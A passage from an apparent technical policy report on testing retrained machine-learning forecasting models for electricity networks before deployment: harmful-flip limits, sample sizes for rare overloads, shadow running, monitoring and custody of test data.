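An operator can retrain its model as often as it likes if each new model needs separate approval before it goes into service. The best direct test of this policy is a financial forecasting study, *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (Dutta, 2026). It used networks that predict whether a cryptocurrency contract's price will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next five minutes. At each scheduled update, a retrained copy ran alongside the working model for a week without affecting it. The copy took over only if its predicted probabilities were better than the working model's by a small fixed margin.

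Over 48 weeks, 114 of 528 retrained models passed. The policy reduced forecast error by 0.15% compared with installing every retrained model immediately, by 0.08% compared with installing every one after a week's wait, and by 0.04% compared with never fully retraining. In the last comparison, the working model still kept adjusting its final layer.

These gains are tiny. A stress test provides stronger evidence. It used a different network design, whose retrained models did well in validation but very badly on new data. The gate rejected 236 of the 240 retrained models, and the error score stayed at 1.07, compared with 12.65 under immediate replacement.

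A network operator couldn't copy this gate exactly. Markets supplied millions of right answers, each within minutes, but a network with 12 overloads a year, spread at random, would have none in about 79% of one-week trials. The gate also compared average error, so a model with several harmful flips could pass. The operator would do better to test the model first on past and simulated overloads, using the input stability and harmful flip clauses. A model that passed could then run silently beside the approved one for a month while engineers investigated each disagreement. A named manager would decide whether to install it, and the operator would keep the old weights in case it had to revert.

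The gate should also check whether the update is worth making. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language model updates, found more negative flips when the gain in performance was smaller. If load forecasting follows the same pattern, a routine monthly retraining that barely improves accuracy may be riskier than a major upgrade that clearly improves it.

### How a requirement can backfire

A limit on change can keep an outdated model in service. Suppose that after three years of heat pump installations, the approved model misses 10% of overloads. A candidate misses only 5%, but the approved model still catches some of those, amounting to 3% of all overloads. The candidate fails the harmful flip clause, even though it would halve missed overloads from 1.2 a year to 0.6.

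The operator needs a second approval route for such cases. It could assess the candidate from scratch and brief engineers on the overloads that the candidate misses but the approved model catches. It should also retest the approved model on recent data and withdraw approval if the model misses more than the 0.8 overloads a year that the hazard calculation allows. Otherwise, a strict rule for new models would keep an old one in use even if it could no longer pass the original test.

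A system can make few errors by withholding every difficult forecast, so abstention can backfire. At the abstention rate in Jeong and colleagues' experiment, the control engineer would have to assess about 190 of 300 transformers every night. Their fallback was a simulator, which avoids the fatigue an engineer would face. Zhang shows the benefit of first setting a limit on how many ordinary questions the model may decline. With a standard cut-off, the image model correctly declined 92% of questions with no valid answer but also withheld 298 correct answers to ordinary questions. When Zhang chose the cut-off so that the model declined at most 0.5% of ordinary questions in a separate calibration set, it declined 74% of the questions with no valid answer and withheld only 8 correct answers. The choice between these cut-offs depends on the harm from each kind of error, so it belongs in the hazard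 analysis.

A limit on how much forecasts may move is the easiest to satisfy badly, because a supplier can meet it by making the model less responsive, which also removes real warnings. To prevent this, the operator can pair each maximum with a minimum. For example, a temperature error of 0.2 °C may move the load forecast by at most 0.3 MVA, but a real fall of 6 °C in the weather forecast must raise the load forecast by at least 1 MVA. The operator can also replay past cold spells and require the alarm to sound at least 12 hours before 95% of overloads. A limit on reversals is also safer than one on the size of revisions.

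### A separate requirement or evidence only

These side effects are a good argument for regulating outcomes instead. A regulator would set targets for damage and power cuts and let operators decide how to meet them. Consistency tests would then be evidence that an operator had acted sensibly, and failing one would not be a breach.

Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026) takes a similar position. It opposes universal error rates and argues that controls which remove most of a system's benefit may be no better than weak ones. It adds that a system can stay within its original tolerance after changes in technology or markets have made a different set-up preferable. The response covers AI in general and doesn't discuss retraining stability, but its arguments also apply to a fixed disagreement limit. A limit that suits a network with many lightly loaded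 transformers could be far too loose for one whose transformers run close to their ratings.

A separate consistency requirement is useful because outcomes arrive too late. With only 12 overloads a year, the first clear evidence of a bad update might be a damaged transformer. Outcomes also depend on the weather, the relay and the engineer, so a supplier can always dispute its share of the blame. A list of overloads that the old model caught and the new one misses is much harder to dispute, and the operator can produce it before installing the new model. European aviation already treats stability as a separate objective, although it leaves applicants to set the levels.

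The remaining disagreement is only about whether exceeding the limit in the harmful flip clause should stop a deployment or merely prompt questions. Frontier Economics accepts that averages are not enough when a rare event could do serious harm. It wants measures and tolerances for each use, and lists a material model update among the possible triggers for a review. The harmful flip clause is such a tolerance, and its limit comes from an outcome target.

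How strict a consistency requirement is should depend on how quickly outcomes would expose a mistake and whether the operator could undo the harm. If a model schedules meter readings, a bad update shows up within weeks and does little harm, so outcome targets are enough. If a model warns of rare overloads, the operator should not deploy an update that breaches the consistency limit unless it approves the updated model from scratch. A regulator could require operators to set limits for such hazards and show how they derived them, without choosing the numbers itself. Repeatability should be a fixed requirement in both cases, because a small network on dedicated hardware can meet it cheaply and it helps investigators whatever the outcomes have been.

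## Checking consistency before deployment

An operator can test each of these clauses before a new model goes into service. The procedure below starts with tests that take little time and effort, so a bad model will usually fail before anyone has spent a month monitoring it. Finding enough cases is the hard part, because showing that harmful flips are rare takes hundreds of overloads and the hypothetical operator has only about 12 a year.

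| Step | What the operator does | What this checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freezes the model, its software and the alarm rules | That every later result concerns the same system |
| 2 | Builds test cases from the operational design domain | That the tests include rare, dangerous conditions |
| 3 | Replays the cases on the computers that will run the model | Repeatability |
| 4 | Disturbs the inputs | Input stability |
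| 5 | Retrains the model several times | Retraining stability |
| 6 | Compares the new model with the approved one, case by case | Harmful flips |
| 7 | Runs the new model on live data without authority to act | Data feeds, timing and surprises |

If the model fails a step, its developers change it and the operator starts the tests again, because the earlier results were for a different model. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) describe the same loop in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, where a model that fails verification goes back to training or data collection. The order of the steps also fits CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, which recommends testing first on purpose-built infrastructure, then on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only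 then in production.

### Freezing the system and choosing the cases

The operator freezes the model by storing everything an investigator would need to rerun it, plus a checksum for each file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). It should also freeze the program that prepares the inputs, the alarm thresholds and the fallback. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the public sector, separates evaluating a model from testing the whole system, including its data flows. Only a test of the whole system would catch a data feed that sends values in kilowatts to a network trained on values in megawatts.

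The test set should contain a larger share of overloads than occurs in operation. The operator's 300 transformers have 109,500 transformer-days a year, with overloads on 12 of them, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The invented test set has 40 overloads in 1,000 cases, about 365 times their natural share.

This helps when counting harmful flips, but it distorts any figure that mixes overloads with other days. Suppose a model catches all 40 overloads and raises 10 false alarms on the other 960 transformer-days. Four out of five alarms in the test set are then real. If those 960 days are typical, the model would raise about 1,140 false alarms in a year, or 95 for every overload. CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the natural frequency of real ones.

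This invented test also overrepresents severely cold weekends, which account for half its cases but only a tenth of real overloads.

| Conditions | Share of real overloads | Test cases | Harmful flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 90% | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Severely cold weekends | 10% | 200 | 8 | 4% |

The raw flip rate is 9 in 400, or 2.25%. Weighting each row's rate by its real share of overloads gives 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%, which is a better estimate for an average year. But if severely cold weekends made up 30% of overloads, the weighted rate would be 1.55%, even though neither model had changed. The operator can avoid relying on the weights by applying its limit to each row separately, because if the flip rate is below 1% in every row, the average is below 1% for any mix of conditions.

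Three years of records contain only 36 overloads, so the operator has to simulate most of its cases. It could replay a real cold evening with the temperature five degrees lower and the load raised to match. Ashmore and colleagues expect verification data to include some deliberately chosen cases and to be independent of the training data.

### How many overloads are enough

In the simplest version of step 6, the new model must catch every overload in the sample that the approved model caught. Suppose its true rate of harmful flips on such overloads is *p*, and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no flips in *n* cases is:

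(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1%, the operator needs a test that a model with a 1% flip rate would pass at most 5% of the time. The chance of such a model having no flips in *n* overloads is 0.99ⁿ. For this to be at most 0.05, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1, so the operator needs 299 overloads. If the approved model catches 95% of overloads, or 11.4 a year, recording 299 caught overloads would take 26 years. The looser limit in the harmful flip clause, 1.7% of all overloads, would require 175 overloads without a flip.

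A test that allows no flips also rejects many good models. A model with a true flip rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, would still fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing a few flips makes the test fairer, but it takes more cases. The probability of exactly *k* flips is:

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. With 773 cases and a true rate of 1%, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three flips are 0.04%, 0.33%, 1.29% and 3.34%, which add up to 5%. A test that allows three flips therefore needs 773 cases.

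| Flips allowed | Overloads needed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% flip rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The operator has to choose a row before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 299 cases, finds one flip, and then adds 174 more to reach the second row. A model with a 1% flip rate then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

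Stricter limits quickly become impractical to test. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999, or about 30,000 overloads without a flip. At 11.4 overloads a year, collecting them would take more than 2,600 years.

These calculations also assume that the test cases are a fair sample of future overloads. The test found zero flips in 299 cases, and the rate of "below 1%" for all other cases is inferred from that result. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that US guidance similarly distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. The two can differ, and each needs its own calculation.

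### Overloads that come in groups

Overloads are rarely independent, because one cold evening can overload ten transformers at once. If the new model mispredicts that evening, it may miss several of those overloads.

The adjustment comes from the variance of a total. If each case has variance *v*, the total for *m* independent cases has variance *mv*. If every two cases in the group have correlation *r*, this adds *m*(*m* − 1)*rv*, so the variance becomes:

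*mv* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the factor in brackets is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the operator needs 1,107 overloads instead of 299. Roughly speaking, flips could occur in clumps of nearly four, so it takes nearly four times as many cases to have the same chance of seeing a clump. This is close to the worst case for a test that allows no flips, so fewer cases may be enough.

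Simulation makes the problem worse. Suppose the approved model caught 34 of the 36 recorded overloads, and engineers simulate ten versions of each one it caught, giving 340 cases. If the correlation between versions of the same overload is 0.3, the 340 cases are equivalent to only 340 ÷ 3.7, or about 92, independent cases. Even if no predictions flipped, the test would show only that the flip rate is below 3.2%.

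The correlation is hard to measure when flips are rare. The operator could estimate it from how often other alarm decisions change together, then try a range of values. The factor is 1.9 for a correlation of 0.1 and 5.5 for 0.5. Whatever the correlation, testing another cold evening adds more information than testing another version of the same one.

### Replaying and disturbing the inputs

The repeatability test has plenty of cases because every transformer-day counts as one. The sample clause requires the backup computer to match the original alarm decision on at least 99.99% of transformer-days, with 95% confidence. In a year of replayed inputs, a computer with a true match rate of exactly 99.99% would average 11 mismatches and would have five or fewer only about 4% of the time, so the operator can accept up to five. The operator should vary the batch size during the replay and investigate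 any mismatches that occur together, because the calculation assumes that mismatches are independent.

The replay should also run at operating speed. In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, a researcher at NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK, describes giving experimental AI agents the radar exams that trainee controllers sit. The researchers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and it then struggled with long-term planning and failed. NATS concluded that the agent was well designed but lacked processing power. Software that switches load in response to live readings may also be short of time, unlike a nightly load forecast.

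In step 4, the operator searches each test day for the most harmful combination of normal instrument errors, or uses a formal verification program if the network is small enough. The sample clause requires the limit to hold on 99% of days with 95% confidence, which again takes 299 independent days without a violation. The operator should also simulate larger faults, such as a thermometer stuck at 4 °C, to check that the fallback takes over.

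### Retrainings are a separate sample

If the operator trains ten networks and tests each on 300 overloads, it has 3,000 results but only ten training runs. By testing more overloads, it can measure those ten networks more precisely, but it learns little about how an eleventh would behave.

Suppose each network either passes or fails the whole test, and a share *q* of all possible retrainings would fail. The probability of ten passes out of ten is (1 − *q*)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, so even after ten passes, up to about a quarter of retrainings could fail. To bring this upper limit below 5%, the operator needs *n* passes out of *n*, with 0.95ⁿ no more than 0.05, which means *n* must be at least 59.

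Comparing the networks in pairs doesn't solve this problem. Ten networks make 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so one unusual network affects a fifth of the comparisons.

An operator that puts every new model through step 6 may not need 59 retrainings. If a quarter of its models fail, it wastes some training time but doesn't install the failed models. The 59 retrainings matter when the operator wants to rely on the training procedure and test later updates less thoroughly. For a small network that takes 20 minutes to train, they would take about 20 hours.

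### Comparing the models on the same cases

Testing both models on the same overloads reveals differences that separate tests would not. In an invented example with 600 overloads, the approved model misses 30 and the new one misses 42.

| | New model catches | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved model catches | 555 | 15 |
| Approved model misses | 3 | 27 |

Testing both models on the same 600 overloads gives stronger evidence than testing each on a different set. Both models missed 27 of the overloads, and their results differed on only 18. If the models were equally good, each of those 18 would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the new model would do worse on at least 15 of them only 0.4% of the time. If the operator had used a different set of 600 for each model, two equally good models would produce a gap this large between their totals, against the new model, about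 7% of the time. Statisticians call the comparison on shared cases McNemar's test, and it too assumes independent cases.

The 15 harmful flips are 2.6% of the 570 overloads that the approved model caught, so the new model also fails the 1% limit. Engineers should examine each of the 15. If 12 of them happened on severely cold weekends, the developers know to add data from such weekends.

### Running without authority

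In the last step, the new model makes a forecast from live data every evening, but the control engineer sees only the approved model's alarms.

A month of this produces 9,000 forecasts but on average only one overload, so it adds almost no evidence about harmful flips. It is useful because it tests the models on live data, while all the earlier steps used stored or simulated data. If the two models disagreed on 0.5% of typical transformer-days in the replay, they should disagree about 45 times in the month. If they disagree 180 times, the live inputs probably differ from the stored ones, perhaps because the weather forecast arrives later than the records suggest.

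The engineer still moves load in response to the approved model's alarms, which hides whether the new model's forecast was right. For an advisory alarm, the operator can correct for this by adding the transferred load back to the meter reading. This correction isn't enough for an automatic system, because each transfer changes the load data the model receives next.

In *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta describe an air traffic control trial that NATS planned for 2026 with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. An AI agent would receive live flight data but give instructions only to simulated aircraft in a digital twin, a computer model of the airspace. Data would flow only one way, out of the operations room, and researchers would compare the agent's performance with that of the human controllers. Because the simulated aircraft follow the agent's instructions, its mistakes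 can develop without endangering anyone.

The results depend on how closely the twin resembles real traffic, and controllers have sometimes told the developers that a scenario was unrealistic. A network operator could connect its automatic system to simulated switches in the same way, but would first have to check the simulation against past load transfers.

### What testing cannot show

Some failure rates are too low to measure with any practical test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

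They find an exception when a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, which reduces the expected time to 1.32 years. The transformer alarm seems to qualify because it makes one forecast per transformer per day. But fast replay helps only if there are enough independent inputs and someone knows the right answer to each. The operator doesn't have 30,000 overloads to replay, although replaying that many would take less than an hour.

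Other researchers are similarly cautious about critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observe that dependability requirements often lie at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

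Quantifying reliability is still worthwhile. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For the transformer alarm, the operator can show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 alarm decisions differ between its computers, but it can't show the same for harmful flips.

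Adding more test cases also doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought to include. Suppose a new tariff makes electricity cheap after midnight, and thousands of electric cars start charging at once. If a model had passed tests on 30,000 overloads that all happened in the early evening, that would be little evidence of how it would perform after midnight. Even if the operator foresaw every condition, customers' habits would change over time, and the test cases would gradually stop representing current loads.

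### Proof, protection and monitoring

A formal proof covers every input in a region, not just a sample. For two small networks, the operator could try to prove that the new forecast is never more than 0.5 MVA below the approved one in a given range of conditions. If the proof succeeded, lowering the new model's threshold from 20 to 19.5 MVA, with a small allowance for rounding, would make harmful flips impossible in that range. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

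Independent protection reduces how much testing the model needs. Suppose testing shows that fewer than 1% of previously caught overloads become harmful flips, and that the thermal relay fails less than 5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, fewer than 1 in 2,000 of those overloads would cause damage through a flip. Establishing the two limits separately, each with 95% confidence, takes 299 overloads and 59 relay tests without a failure, although the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%. Testing the combined system directly would take 5,990 overloads without a failure for 95% confidence.

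The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli doubt that this holds for separately written programs, and argue that no feasible experiment could confirm it when the required reliability is very high. The assumption is more plausible for a relay with its own sensor than for a second neural network trained on the same records as the first.

Monitoring can detect drift. CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components, watching for anomalies, and setting thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. Missed overloads are too rare to reveal drift quickly, so the operator can track forecast error on all 300 transformers instead.

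Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 MVA, and forecasts become 0.1 MVA too low on average. If the 300 errors each night were independent, the shift would be obvious within days. But the transformers share the same weather, so their errors are likely to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the group formula gives a factor of 90.7, and each night's errors give only as much information as about three independent ones. If errors are independent from one night to the next, detecting the shift (at twice its standard error) would take about 44 nights, which is slow but much faster than waiting for overloads.

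### Who should hold the test data

A supplier that holds the test cases can tune its model to them, perhaps without meaning to. Even a hidden test set becomes less useful if the supplier can take the test repeatedly. A model with a flip rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier submitted 12 such models and their results were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed.

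The operator is best placed to keep the test set because it has the records and suffers the consequences of a missed overload. It could give the supplier only a pass or fail and a summary by type of condition. The supplier will reasonably ask to see the failures so that it can fix them. The operator can release those cases for training, but should then replace them in the test set. It should also limit the number of attempts, or require a stricter result for each new one.

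An operator that trains its own model has the same conflict of interest as a supplier, so a separate team or an outside assessor should hold the test cases. Outside assessors also need access to the model. techUK's *One year on* reports that a consortium in Britain, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, is working out what access developers need to give assurance providers.

Pooling data across operators would help with the shortage of overloads. Twenty operators with 11.4 caught overloads a year each would collect 299 in about 16 months, while a single operator would need 26 years. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because a national cold spell affects all the operators at once and their networks differ.

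A pooled dataset would also show where many networks are weakest. CISA warns that attackers could use centralised operational data to plan more targeted attacks, and advises against exposing production data in test environments. It would be safer to leave each operator's data where it is, send the model there for testing, and give only the counts to a central body.

### Shared facilities and measurement institutes

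Britain is building some of the institutions that could do this. In January 2026, the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026 (DSIT, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The work includes research on performance measures, with a focus on highly capable AI systems, and support for companies that develop assurance products.

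NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* says that the centre will help make assessments more repeatable and comparable, with methods for defining what they measure and quantifying the uncertainty. It could usefully publish a standard protocol for consistency tests. If one supplier reports a 1% disagreement rate on random days and another reports 1% on overloads, the figures aren't comparable. A protocol could specify the cases, the weighting and the correction for groups, and require a confidence limit with every rate. The centre's remit covers AI in general, so it is uncertain whether it will work on small forecasting networks.

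Shared test environments are more advanced in air traffic control. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) presents a twin for training and evaluating AI agents. The Alan Turing Institute is building an open "proving ground" where developers, operators and regulators can test AI for critical infrastructure against measurable outcomes, beginning with air traffic control through the DARTER project. According to Digital Catapult's *UK Digital Twin Centre to accelerate digital twin innovation*, DARTER aims to let operators and regulators see in real time whether a digital twin remains trustworthy. This matters for step 7 because a model that would fail in service can pass tests on a twin that no longer matches the real system.

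An electricity version could simulate overloads that no single operator has recorded and run every supplier's model on the same cases. techUK treats test environments and measurement science as shared foundations for assurance across critical infrastructure. A supplier could complete most of steps 2 to 5 once at such a facility, instead of repeating them for every customer. Each operator would still have to replay the model on its own computers, compare it with the model it had approved, and run it on its own live data.
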